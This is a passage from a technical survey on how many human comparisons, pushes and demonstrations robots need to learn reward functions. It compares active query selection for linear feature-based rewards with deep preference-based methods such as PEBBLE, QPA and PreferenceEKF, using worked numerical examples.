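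Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that expected volume removal has a serious flaw, because a question that provides no information can get the top score. If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, each answer has a 50% chance under every candidate, and the total again falls to 0.5 whichever she picks. No question with two options can score higher, so this one ties with the comparison of A and B. They conclude that the method works in practice because the search for the best question usually gets stuck at some other, more useful one.

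Their alternative is information gain, which they write as a difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = uncertainty about her answer − average uncertainty if the weights were known

Before the first question, the robot considers answers A and B equally likely, so its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. If it knew the person's weights, 0.28 bits would remain for either of the extreme weight pairs, because that person would answer quite consistently, and 0.84 bits for either of the middle pairs. The average is 0.56, so the question gains about 0.44 bits. Showing the same trajectory twice gains nothing, because the person's answer would be a coin flip even if the robot knew the weights. If two trajectories differed twice as much as A and B in both features, the gain would rise to 0.72 bits. Information gain thus favours questions that the person finds easy to answer but whose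 answers the robot can't predict.

It also gives the robot a rule for when to stop asking questions. If answering a question takes effort equivalent to 0.3 bits, the robot should ask the person to compare A and B but skip a question that gains only 0.1 bits. Bıyık and colleagues prove that once no single question gains enough to justify the effort, no series of questions would either, because the expected gain from a question does not grow as other answers come in.

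People can also be allowed to answer "about equal". In the 2019 model, with the setting used in the simulations, a person chooses this option 46% of the time when the two rewards are equal and 10% of the time when they differ by 3. Offering the option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. In three of the four simulated tasks, part of the improvement came from the "about equal" answers themselves, from which the robot learns that the two rewards are close.

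In the accompanying user study, 15 people taught a simulated car and a simulated tossing robot, and 12 taught a physical Fetch arm to reach past obstacles. Each person answered 30 questions per task in random order, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that people could not tell apart, and participants later preferred the motion learned through information gain. Before starting, participants ranked the features in plain language, which was meant to make their answers more consistent. People who have not thought about features such as the gripper's distance from the table may answer less reliably.

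### How many comparisons the studies used

In Bıyık and Sadigh's driving task, searching for one good question at a time took 79 seconds per question, so 150 questions would keep a person waiting for over three hours. They therefore select ten questions at once from a pool of 500,000 prepared pairs, which takes about 5.5 seconds per question, or 14 minutes for 150. Part of the speedup comes from the prepared pool, since the slower method searches the continuous space of possible motions.

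In a batch of ten questions, the robot chooses the tenth without knowing the answers to the other nine. The ten questions that are individually most informative also tend to be nearly identical. One remedy, successive elimination, starts with the 200 most informative questions and repeatedly discards the less informative of the two most similar ones until ten remain. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) adds a method based on determinantal point processes, which are used to select sets whose members are both useful and dissimilar. With simulated teachers, this method beat the other batch methods in four of five tasks.

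| Study | Tasks and number of features | Teachers | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues, 2018 | Driving, 7 | 10 people | 20 per question type | People chose the motion learned with feature questions 74% of the time |
| Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018 | Driving, 4; tossing, 4 | 10 people | 150 per task | Sensible driving after 70, reasonable convergence in tossing after 100 |
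| Bıyık and colleagues, 2019 | Driving, 4; tossing, 4; reaching, 3 | 15 people in simulation, 12 with the arm | 15 per criterion | People preferred information gain in driving and tossing |
| Bıyık and colleagues, 2024 | Five simulated tasks, 3 to 6 | Programs that made no errors | 60, or 90 with 6 features | Batches learned faster than random questions |

The 2024 paper also reports the 2018 user study, so the two papers provide only one set of human results on batches.

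With four features and the scale fixed, three weights are free. The earlier calculation also had three free weights and gave a minimum of about 80 answers at 73% accuracy. The 70 and 100 comparisons in the human study are close to that minimum. The agreement is only rough, because Bıyık and Sadigh judged convergence by watching the resulting motion and did not set a required precision. In the driving test, they also fixed the car's speed and let the learned reward control only the steering.

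The totals of 15 and 20 are smaller because those studies tested which of two methods learned a better reward from the same number of answers. A person can prefer one of two rewards even when neither is accurate, so these totals don't show that 20 comparisons are enough for seven driving features.

Even 150 answers left some uncertainty about the weights. The estimates were less certain for two of the ten drivers, who had unusual preferences. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable if the car kept its speed. If two people interpret the same clip differently, a collision feature with a fixed definition can't represent both views.

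The simulated studies measure success by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights. An alignment of 1 is perfect, but 0.9 still leaves an angle of 26 degrees. The 2024 study notes criticism of this measure and also reports how well the learned reward predicts held-out answers.

### Do chosen questions beat random ones?

Choosing questions carefully is worth the effort only if the robot would learn more slowly from random ones. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) write in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* that active methods with linear or similarly simple rewards are "not significantly more data efficient than random sampling in practice". Dorsa Sadigh co-wrote both this paper and three of the four studies in the table, so the disagreement is not between rival groups.

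Hejna and Sadigh support the statement by citing two papers, one about visual question answering, where a program answers questions about pictures, and one about practical obstacles to active learning. Their own experiment compared chosen and random questions for training a reward network on simulated manipulation tasks. The chosen questions helped in some tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference in others. Neither the cited papers nor the experiment measures how fast a robot learns a few weights on known features.

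The active-learning papers did measure that, but mostly with simulated teachers. Their clearest result per question comes from Bıyık and Sadigh's study, in an artificial system where the controls were themselves the features, so random questions covered the feature space evenly. With Bradley–Terry noise in the teacher's answers, and averaged over ten runs, choosing questions one at a time worked best, choosing them in batches came second and random questions came last. The 2024 study used 100 random reward functions per task and noiseless teachers. Over the first four minutes of learning, including computing time, its best batch method clearly outperformed both random questions and the one-at-a-time method.

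A weak optimiser can cancel the advantage. In the Lunar Lander and tossing tasks, the one-at-a-time method performed poorly in both batch studies. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to its search over continuous motions, which fails to find good questions in those tasks, while the batch methods avoid the problem by choosing from a fixed pool.

The advantage of active selection also depends on the pool from which random questions are drawn. The 2024 pool consisted of trajectories that the robot produced by taking random actions, and many random pairs were redundant. Suppose two trajectories differ in the same features as A and B, but only a tenth as much. Under the four-candidate belief, the expected information gain falls from 0.44 bits to about 0.009, so it would take roughly 50 such questions to provide as much information as comparing A and B. In Basu and colleagues' pool, every trajectory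 was optimal for some plausible reward. Random pairs from that pool would probably differ more, which would leave less room for active selection to improve on them.

None of these studies asked people random questions for comparison. The 2018 user study used only successive elimination, the 2019 study compared two active criteria, and Basu and colleagues compared two types of question. So the evidence for active selection with linear rewards is fairly good in simulation, but there is none from people. Hejna and Sadigh's experience is a reason to expect a smaller advantage with people. Their method often chose questions whose options looked identical to a human teacher, so they let people skip questions and mixed in more random ones. Volume removal had caused the same problem with linear rewards. Information gain reduces this problem if the model of human error is about right, but in the 2019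 simulations information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose questions in a different way. Their method also assumes a linear reward over given features and answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model. It looks only at the feature differences x between the two trajectories in each pair and greedily picks pairs that increase the determinant of

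V = λI + Σ x xᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and λ a constant. The determinant is large when the questions cover many directions in feature space. With two features and λ = 1, asking twice about the difference (1, 0.5) gives a determinant of 3.5, while asking once about (1, 0.5) and once about the perpendicular difference (0.5, −1) gives 5.06. Because this calculation doesn't use the answers, the robot can choose a whole batch beforehand and several people can answer it in parallel. For the same reason, it doesn't take into account whether a question is hard to answer.

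They tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole and computed the answers from the task's built-in reward. All versions of their algorithm used at most 150 questions and performed about as well as reinforcement learning on the true reward. The version with question selection used significantly fewer questions than the others, which used every pair they had collected. This shows that many of those questions were unnecessary, but not whether a random subset of the same size would have done as well.

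### Asking which feature mattered

Because hand-specified features have names, a robot that uses them can ask a person which feature mattered most in a comparison, which an end-to-end learner can't do. Basu and colleagues ask this question in addition to the comparison. With seven features, the answer can provide up to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, compared with at most 1 bit from the comparison itself.

In their model, a person is more likely to name a feature the more it contributes, where its contribution is its weight times the size of the difference in that feature between the trajectories. Suppose two trajectories differ by 0.5 in a feature with weight 4 and by 1 in a feature with weight 1, so the contributions are 2 and 1. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the person names the first feature 73% of the time. With 2.5, the value assumed in the simulations, this rises to 92%. The person's choice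 between the trajectories indicates only which has the higher total reward, while the feature they name also indicates which feature contributed most to the difference.

Ten students with at least a year of driving experience answered 20 questions of each type and then compared the two resulting cars in ten new traffic situations. They chose the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time. The features were things any driver could name, such as the distance to other cars, and Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on features people can understand.

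People could also skip the feature question when they were unsure. In a simulation with one true reward, allowing skips raised the probability assigned to the true weights after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. The researchers then gave the robot an accurate model of when people would skip, so that it could avoid those questions, and the probability fell to 0.003. They suspect that volume removal, the criterion for choosing questions, interacts badly with this model. A more accurate model of the teacher can therefore make learning worse if the criterion for choosing questions is poor.

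### Learning from a push

With a correction, the person decides what the robot learns about, so the robot doesn't have to search for a question. Losey and colleagues' work on physical corrections uses an update that follows from two assumptions: the pushed trajectory is better than the planned one, and a single push is weak evidence. Let ŵ be the current weights and ΔΦ the change in feature totals that the push causes. The new weights should give the change a high reward while staying close to the old ones, so the robot maximises

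w·ΔΦ − ‖w − ŵ‖² / (2α)

where α sets how far one push can move the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

new weights = ŵ + α × ΔΦ

If the push increases a feature's total, that feature's weight goes up in proportion.

Suppose the coffee robot starts with weights of −1 for height, 1 for distance and −2 for tilt, while the person's true weights are −1, 4 and −2. The robot passes too close to the laptop, and she pushes it away. The push adds 0.5 to the distance total, but it also raises the arm slightly and tips the cup, which adds 0.1 to height and 0.2 to tilt. With α = 2, the weights become −0.8, 2 and −1.6. After three such pushes, they are −0.4, 4 and −0.8. The weight on distance is now correct, but the penalty for tilting the cup has shrunk by more than half.

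The one-feature-at-a-time version changes a single weight per push to prevent this unintended learning. A simple rule scales the features to a common range and picks the one whose total changed most. Here it would pick distance each time, and three pushes would bring the weights to exactly −1, 4 and −2. However, she would need separate pushes to correct both distance and tilt, and if the rule picks the wrong feature, the whole step goes to the wrong weight. The idea also applies to comparisons. In a 2019 study, Bıyık and colleagues test a cost that favours pairs of trajectories differing mainly in one feature, and they cite a 2018 study by Bajcsy and colleagues on one-feature corrections as a reason to expect faster learning.

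A comparison leads to nearly the same update. The step that makes the observed answer more probable is also proportional to ΔΦ, but it is multiplied by the probability the robot had given to the other answer. If the robot had given her choice a probability of 95%, the step is a twentieth of what it would be without this factor. The push update has no such factor, so a fourth push would raise the weight on distance to 5. In practice the robot replans after every push, and the person stops pushing once its path looks right to her. The number of pushes therefore depends on how wrong the robot was at the start and on the size of α. It can be very small, because the weights only need to be precise enough for the current task.

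### Learning from a demonstration

A demonstration can update the same belief as a comparison. Suppose the person could demonstrate any of three paths past the laptop: B, with totals of 1 for height and 1 for distance; A, with 2 and 1.5; and a high path, with 4 and 2. She demonstrates A. Under the four candidate pairs of weights from before, the probability of this demonstration is 12%, 42%, 27% and 5%. Starting from equal beliefs, Bayes' rule gives the four pairs probabilities of 14%, 49%, 31% and 6%. This one demonstration raised the probability of the true weights about as far as the two comparisons did, because it is evidence that she prefers A to both the lower path and the higher one.

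To update a single estimate instead of a belief, the robot can use a rule with the same form as the one for pushes:

new weights = ŵ + α × (Φ(demonstration) − average Φ the robot expects under ŵ)

The estimate stops changing when the robot's expected feature totals equal those of the demonstrations, which is the matching condition behind Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The average is easy to compute over three paths, but a seven-jointed arm has an enormous number of paths, so the robot has to approximate the average by planning or sampling. This takes computing time but no extra human input.

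A person can also begin with a demonstration and continue with comparisons. If she demonstrates A and then picks A over B, the probability of the true weights rises from 49% to 62%. As Bıyık and colleagues note, the information-gain criterion works with this kind of start, because it requires only a belief over the weights.

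## Learning the whole reward with a deep network

A robot with three known features can ask all its questions before it starts to act. But a reward network that takes raw states as input is reliable only near the states that people have judged, and a robot keeps reaching new states as it improves. Deep preference-based reinforcement learning therefore collects comparisons throughout training. Its best-known experiments used between 50 and 50,000 comparisons, and much of that variation comes from differences in tasks, teachers and tests.

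### One turn of the loop

PEBBLE, the 2021 method that explores before any labelling, is a good example because Lee and colleagues report all its settings. In one of their experiments, a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk from at most 1,400 comparisons.

The robot first explores for 10,000 steps. In place of a task reward, it receives

r(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

where s_k is the k-th nearest state among those it has stored so far. A state far from everything in the store earns more, which pushes the robot into unfamiliar positions.

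The method then draws a large random batch of pairs of 50-step segments from the store and keeps the pairs whose answers it can't predict. A teacher answers 140 of these comparisons in one session. The method adds the answers to all the earlier ones and fits three reward networks to the whole set.

The three networks form an ensemble. They start from different random parameters, so their predictions tend to agree where the labels determine the reward and can differ elsewhere. Suppose that for one pair of segments they give segment A a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of winning, and that for another pair all three predict 50%. A label for the first pair would be strong evidence against either the first or the third network, whereas all three predict that the second pair is nearly a tie. Christiano and colleagues select pairs by the variance between networks, which favours the first pair. PEBBLE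 normally selects pairs whose predicted probability is close to 50%, which would rate the two about equally.

After fitting the reward networks, PEBBLE replaces every stored reward with their new estimate, a step called relabelling. Suppose the robot once stood on one leg, and the early networks gave that state a reward of 0.6 while the current ones give it −0.2. Without relabelling, the policy would train on both values. PEBBLE needs this step because its policy learner reuses old experience many times. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but those need far more steps. On a four-legged walking task, Lee and colleagues found that relabelling improved performance significantly and that the initial exploration improved it further.

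The policy now trains on the new reward for 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes. The robot moves differently afterwards, so its store contains new kinds of segments when the next session begins. Ten sessions use up the 1,400 comparisons over 200,000 steps.

### Where the labels go

The network in this loop needs labels to learn the features, to learn how to combine them, and to keep the reward accurate as the robot reaches new states. Each label adjusts every layer of the network at once, so the total number of labels doesn't divide neatly among these three purposes. Some of the experiments still give an idea of how many labels each one takes.

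One answer comparing two 50-step segments covers 100 states but doesn't identify which of them mattered. The network has to learn that from many answers. Showing people single states instead would remove the ambiguity, but Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. A segment also shows motion and context that a single state may not.

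The 2017 robot tasks were probably easy cases for finding features. Their true rewards were simple formulas over distances, positions and velocities, and the simulator provides many of these quantities directly. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues likewise chose joint measurements over camera images, because images would add the separate problem of learning a representation. By contrast, the coffee robot's raw state doesn't include its distance from the laptop. Counts from these benchmarks therefore cover only part of the human input needed to find features in a kitchen.

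The need for labels on new states as the agent reaches them is easier to see. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, their method performed poorly with the same number of labels. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The early labels had captured part of the true reward, and maximising that part led the agent into behaviour that no one had judged.

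The same thing could happen on the desk. If the arm at first moves only near its starting position, a person's answers can teach the network that a tilted cup is bad, but they can't teach it about the laptop until the arm gets there. A reward with hand-specified features has this problem too, but one good comparison near the laptop improves the estimate of a weight that applies everywhere. A network may need more answers for other arm positions and other places on the desk.

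The exact timing of labels seems to matter less than having some throughout. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared an even schedule with one that doubled the size of the first session and one that halved it, keeping the total number of labels the same. Neither alternative gave a large gain on most tasks.

### Counts by task and teacher

| Study | Task | Teacher | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
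| Christiano and colleagues | Eight simulated robot tasks | People | 700 | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Christiano and colleagues | Seven Atari games | People | 5,500 | Substantial learning on most games |
| Christiano and colleagues | Backflips, running on one leg, driving level with other cars | The researchers | 800 to 1,300 | Behaviour judged from video |
| PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues | Three simulated walking and running tasks | Program without errors | 400 to 1,400 | Matched training on the true reward with 1,400 |
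| PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues | Closing a drawer, opening a window or a door, pressing a button | Program without errors | 2,500 to 10,000 | Matched training on the true reward |
| PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues | Opening a drawer, sweeping an object into a hole | Program without errors | 25,000 to 50,000 | Matched training on the true reward |
| PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues | Swinging a pole, waving a leg, backflips | The researchers | 50 to 200 | Behaviour judged from video |

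The researchers set these numbers in advance as budgets. A budget of 25,000 comparisons was enough for opening a drawer, but a smaller one might have been too. The counts also date from 2017 and 2021, and later methods have learned more from equal budgets.

Even so, the differences between tasks are large. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, 700 comparisons take a person under an hour, while 25,000 would take between 21 and 35 hours, though no person gave those 25,000 answers. Part of the difference may come from segment length, which Lee and colleagues cut from 50 steps to 10 for the manipulation tasks. They also randomized the starting and goal positions in every episode, so the reward had to work for many arrangements of the same scene. The drawer task may also be hard because the arm has to find the handle before any segment shows the drawer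 moving.

The experiments that used the fewest comparisons also had the weakest tests of the learned reward. In 2017 a simulated one-legged robot learned backflips from 900 comparisons, and with PEBBLE a similar robot needed only 50. In both cases the researchers, who knew what the algorithm needed, gave the answers themselves. They judged the results from video and didn't measure how closely the learned reward matched what they wanted. The fall from 900 to 50 suggests progress, but the experiments weren't a controlled test of the two methods. PEBBLE's advantage is better documented on the walking tasks, where the older method couldn't match training on the true reward even with up to 2,100 comparisons.

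A hand-designed reward isn't always the right standard. A simulated walker reached the maximum score on its built-in reward while using only one leg. Lee and colleagues used 200 comparisons to teach it to walk on both legs.

Many simulators end an episode when the robot falls over, so the agent can learn that falling is bad even if it never sees a reward. Christiano and colleagues also replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn from the comparisons. An experiment that kept the endings would need fewer labels, because the agent could learn partly from them.

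Demonstrations can also replace the agent's aimless behaviour at the start of training. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined preferences with demonstrations on nine games. Its agents beat a version that only imitated the demonstrations in seven games, and played better than people in two, without using the game's own score. PEBBLE's exploration phase also replaces the aimless early behaviour, but doesn't need a demonstrator.

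### When the teacher makes mistakes

On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as 3,300 perfect ones, or slightly better. If random errors were the only cause, an error rate of about 8% would explain the gap, since an answer that is wrong 8% of the time carries at most 0.6 bits. Christiano and colleagues list other possible causes. Different contractors labelled the same run and may have disagreed, and they worked at uneven rates, so the labels bunched in a few parts of the game. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human labels, possibly because its one- or two-second clips are confusing.

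People also did better than the program on one game, Enduro. It is a driving game in which an agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent learned faster from their answers than from the game's own score.

By the same count of bits, the simulated teacher in *B-Pref* that flips 10% of its labels provides 0.53 bits per answer, so in principle about twice as many labels could make up for the errors. Lee and colleagues kept the number of labels fixed, so the poor results with this teacher don't show whether doubling it would have been enough. They also tried label smoothing, a standard remedy that trains the network to give slightly less certain answers, but it didn't help.

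On the four-legged walking task, teachers who skipped some pairs or declared ties led to better results than a teacher who always picked the segment with the higher reward. Picking the slightly better of two almost equal segments is correct, but it can make the network exaggerate the difference. *RIME* (2024), a method for noisy preferences that uses the same simulated teachers, gives the threshold for a tie as a tenth of the current policy's average return, scaled down to the length of a segment. If a 1,000-step episode earns 400 on average, two 50-step segments tie when they differ by less than 2. As the robot improves, the teacher needs a larger difference before stating a preference.

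Lee and colleagues also studied query selection on the four-legged task, with 2,000 comparisons. Choosing pairs for which the networks' predictions were uncertain led to higher returns than choosing pairs at random, even though the teacher judged more of the uncertain pairs to be ties. Pairs chosen to cover the stored experience evenly did no better than random ones. In the earlier PEBBLE experiments, uncertainty-based selection had helped on this task but not on two simpler locomotion tasks.

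### Questions about behaviour the robot has left behind

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for these mixed results in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A question can improve the reward network overall but do little for the current policy. Suppose the coffee robot has learned to swing wide of the laptop and now spills only when it puts the cup down. The three networks may disagree most about two segments from its first hour, when it moved erratically over the keyboard. Asking a person to compare those segments would make the reward more accurate over the keyboard, where the robot no longer goes, but wouldn't help it put the cup down without spilling.

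Old segments soon outnumber recent ones in the store. If the store holds 500 episodes of equal length and only the last ten resemble the robot's current behaviour, 100 random pairs of segments will contain about four segments from those ten episodes.

Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a point that moves across a 10-by-10 square towards a goal. They ran PEBBLE with random selection and with selection by disagreement, and both typically picked segments outside the region the current policy visited. When they restricted the choice to recent segments, the agent learned much faster. The learned reward differed from the true one, but it discouraged detours more strongly.

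Their full method, QPA, picks random pairs from a small buffer of the most recent trajectories. It draws half of the policy's training data from the same buffer, so the policy trains on behaviour where the learned reward has just become more accurate. It also cuts 20 shorter pairs out of each labelled pair and gives them the same label. Hu and colleagues tested QPA on six locomotion and three manipulation tasks with an error-free simulated teacher. With the same number of comparisons, it clearly outperformed PEBBLE and a successor called SURF, which adds labels that the network predicts itself. Results on the manipulation tasks varied more from run to run.

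QPA changes several things at once, so the gain doesn't all come from better questions. When Hu and colleagues added the changes one at a time, asking about recent behavior helped, but the method also needed the change to the policy's training data. They tested the choice of questions more directly by drawing 20% or 50% of them from the whole store while keeping the number of labels the same. Performance fell on the locomotion tasks.

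The 2017 method largely avoided this mismatch because it used fresh experience. PEBBLE reused old experience, which introduced the mismatch, but it still needed fewer labels overall.

Queries about recent behavior also have a drawback, because they make the reward accurate along the robot's current path but leave it less certain elsewhere. On some of the harder tasks, QPA's policy stopped improving once the labels stopped, as one would expect if the policy had moved beyond the region where its reward was reliable. Someone who wants to reuse the reward on another desk may prefer broader queries. With hand-specified features, the choice should matter less, because an answer about the robot's first hour still helps determine the weights it uses today.

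### Sixty-eight answers in 200 dimensions

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained reward networks with far fewer labels. Their method, PreferenceEKF, uses a warm-up set of 8 labelled pairs followed by 60 questions, for a total of 68 labels.

The aim is to choose questions by information gain, as the earlier robots with linear rewards did, but a belief over a network's parameters is much harder to represent than one over three weights. Zhou and Biyik's network has two layers of 64 units, or about 5,400 parameters if it takes 17 inputs. Even a Gaussian belief over these would need a table of 29 million numbers to record how their uncertainties are related.

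PreferenceEKF therefore lets the network vary in only 200 directions:

θ = Az + θ*

Here θ* is a fixed starting network, z is a list of 200 numbers, and the matrix A converts z into changes to all the parameters. The table for z has only 40,000 entries. To find the directions, the method trains an ordinary network on the 8 warm-up pairs for 420 steps, discards the first 20, and keeps every second network after that, which gives 200 snapshots. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions in which the snapshots differ most.

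The method updates its belief about z with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. In this case the unknown position is z, and each answer is a measurement:

new z = old z + K × (answer − predicted probability)

The answer is 1 if the teacher picks A and 0 otherwise. The gain K is large when the belief is uncertain and when the prediction depends strongly on z.

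An example with a single direction shows how this works. Zhou and Biyik set both the initial variance of the belief and the variance of the measurement noise to 0.07. Suppose that raising z by 1 raises the reward difference between A and B by 4. If the network gives A a 50% chance of being picked, the gain is 0.5. When the teacher picks A, z rises by 0.25 and its variance falls by half. If the network had instead given A a 95% chance, the gain would be only 0.18. Picking A would then raise z by less than 0.01, while picking B would lower it by 0.17. After each update, the method doesn't need that answer again, whereas its rivals retrain on every answer collected so far.

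Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 datasets from D4RL, a collection of recorded trajectories. The datasets cover simulated walking robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and movement through mazes. For each dataset, the method selected questions from 150,000 prepared pairs. A simulated teacher answered according to the Bradley–Terry model and made mistakes on roughly 5% to 15% of pairs.

The four rival methods represent the uncertainty differently. The first trains an ensemble of five networks. The second uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to imitate an ensemble. The third, a Laplace approximation, fits a Gaussian around the trained parameters. The fourth, LLMCMC, takes random samples of only the last layer's parameters.

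All five methods were scored on log-likelihood, which measures how probable a learned reward makes the answers to 3,000 unseen comparisons. In one set of runs, PreferenceEKF averaged −0.255, which corresponds to giving the observed answer a probability of about 77%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The ensemble reached about 73% with 100 networks and 60% with the usual five. Dropout did slightly worse than a coin flip. Over the whole course of learning on the 12 datasets, PreferenceEKF significantly outperformed every other method except LLMCMC, which did about as well. LLMCMC took 780 minutes to train, while PreferenceEKF took 12.

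PreferenceEKF did almost as well with random questions as with chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The ensemble gained much more from chosen questions. Most of PreferenceEKF's advantage therefore seems to come from how it learns from each answer. It also beat its rivals without the warm-up set, using random directions and no initial labels.

Sixty-eight yes-or-no answers carry at most 68 bits, or about a third of a bit for each of the 200 directions, so they can't come close to determining z. The predictions can still be fairly good if many of the directions barely affect which segment is preferred, though 77% leaves plenty of room for error. Zhou and Biyik also found the method sensitive to all its noise settings, which they tuned. A user who had to tune them on held-out human answers would need more than 68 answers.

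The results were much weaker when Zhou and Biyik used answers from crowd workers. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and choosing which questions to ask didn't help any method. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a belief with a single peak can't represent. With camera images, the method started from 150 labelled pairs instead of 8, even though its image network was pretrained on other data.

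### Why 68 and 25,000 measure different things

PEBBLE and PreferenceEKF learned from different kinds of data, so the gap between their comparison counts does not show that labelling became several hundred times more efficient. PreferenceEKF used D4RL trajectories recorded before the comparisons began. Trained policies and a human operator had produced many of them, so the segments already showed meaningful behaviour. PEBBLE's arm had to learn how to move a drawer, and its reward had to stay useful as the arm's movements changed. The drawer task took 25,000 comparisons at 128 per session, or about 195 sessions spread over more than 900,000 steps.

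The two experiments also used different measures of success. Lee and colleagues counted how often the arm completed the task. Zhou and Biyik measured how well a network predicted answers about segments from the recordings it learned from. A learned reward can predict these answers well and still overrate some movement that the recordings don't contain. A policy trained online on such a reward is likely to find that movement, as the Pong agent did.

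The comparisons also differ in size. Each one contains two segments, which were 10 steps long for the drawer task and 50 for D4RL, so the 25,000 drawer comparisons contained 500,000 steps and the 68 D4RL comparisons contained 6,800. Counting steps instead of comparisons reduces the ratio from 368 to 74. A fair test would run both methods on the same task with the same teacher, and give both the same recordings or none.

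### Policies that hardly need the reward

Zhou and Biyik also trained policies on their learned rewards, using offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from recorded data. Averaged over the 12 datasets, the policies from all five methods performed similarly, and did as well as policies trained on the true reward or slightly worse. Yet the learned rewards differed widely in how well they predicted the teacher's answers.

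The offline algorithm helps to explain this. It trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected:

weight of an action = exp(3 × advantage)

The advantage is the estimated return of the action minus the return normally expected from that state. An action with an advantage of 0.5 gets a weight of 4.5. If every reward is zero, every advantage is zero and all actions get a weight of 1, so the policy imitates the data. When an expert produced the data, that is a good policy, even though the reward contains no information about what the expert wanted. A wrong reward changes the weights, but it can only favour actions that are in the data.

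So an offline task can be solved with a poor reward, and success on it is weak evidence that the reward is right. Offline tests can still be informative when the reward affects performance. Zhou and Biyik also trained policies with every reward set to zero. On most of the 12 datasets, these policies were at the lower end of performance and policies trained with the true reward were at the upper end. Where the two score about the same, a policy's score can't distinguish a learned reward from no reward.

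## Experiments that compare the two on the same task

The studies of linear rewards and of deep networks mostly used different tasks, so we can't tell from their counts of human input how much of the difference comes from the representation. A few research groups have trained both kinds of reward on the same task. They disagree about which is better, largely because they used different kinds of true reward in their tests.

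### What a fair comparison needs

Both learners should receive the same human input, which means more than an equal number of answers. Suppose the coffee robot's three-weight model picks 20 comparisons and a network then trains on the same answers. Those comparisons were chosen to distinguish between candidate weights, so the network might have learned more from different ones. If each learner picks its own 20 comparisons, the experiment tests each method as a whole, including how it chooses questions. Any extra input that only one method needs, such as demonstrations that teach it a feature, should count toward that method's total.

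Both learners should also be evaluated on the same test set, and the choice of test set can decide the result. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) generated trajectories for a simulated car by choosing random actions, and in most of them the car only moved back and forth. They therefore rejected trajectories that were too similar to ones already in the test set. They warn that if the test set is too large, random questions can appear to work as well as actively chosen ones, or better, because the same dull trajectories fill both the training set and the test set.

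The hardest condition concerns the true reward, because an experimenter who knows it can largely determine which learner wins by choosing the features. Suppose an experimenter simulates the person from the coffee example and gives one learner exactly the three features she cares about. That learner only has to find three numbers in a formula that is already right, while a network has to find the formula too. If the experimenter removes distance from the list, no number of answers can lead that learner to the right reward. A real designer writes the list without knowing the true reward and probably gets part of it right. An experiment can imitate this by using real people's answers, or features written by someone who doesn't know the true reward.

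Changing one thing at a time also helps. End-to-end learning replaces both the designer's features and the weighted sum of those features, and either change could require more human input.

### A more flexible function of the same features

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first kept the features the same and changed only the function that maps them to reward. The learners watched demonstrations in small grid worlds. One of these, Objectworld, is a 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects scattered at random. A cell's reward is positive if the cell is within 3 cells of colour 1 and within 2 cells of colour 2, negative if it meets only the first condition, and zero otherwise. The learners received either the distance to the nearest object of each colour or yes-or-no features such as "within 3 cells of colour 1".

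These features contain everything needed to compute the reward, but no weighted sum of them equals it. Being near colour 2 raises the reward from, say, −1 to 1 when colour 1 is also near, but makes no difference when colour 1 is far away. A weighted sum would add the same amount in both cases. If the designer had also written a feature for "near both colours", a weight of −1 on "near colour 1" and 2 on "near both colours" would give the right reward.

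Wulfmeier and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers by the rule

change in θ ∝ sum over states s of (demonstrated visits to s − expected visits to s) × ∂r_θ(s)/∂θ

The rule raises a cell's reward if the demonstrator visits that cell more often than the current reward predicts. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the rule reduces to the feature-matching update for demonstrations.

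They also tested a Gaussian process, which has no fixed list of weights. It predicts the reward of a new state from reference states whose rewards it has estimated, and relies most on those with similar features. A common measure of similarity is

k(x, x′) = exp(−θ‖x − x′‖²)

where θ is now a single number that sets how fast similarity fades. With θ = 1, two states at a distance of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.78, and two states at a distance of 2 have a similarity of 0.02. The model can fit many shapes, but it assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards.

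The simulated demonstrator followed the best policy but took random actions 30% of the time. Wulfmeier and colleagues scored each learner by how much return an agent loses when it plans with the learned reward instead of the true one, both on the training map and on new random maps. In Objectworld, the weighted sum did poorly. The Gaussian process learned a good reward from few demonstrations, and the network matched it when given more demonstrations. The network also overfitted slightly more when the map contained irrelevant colours.

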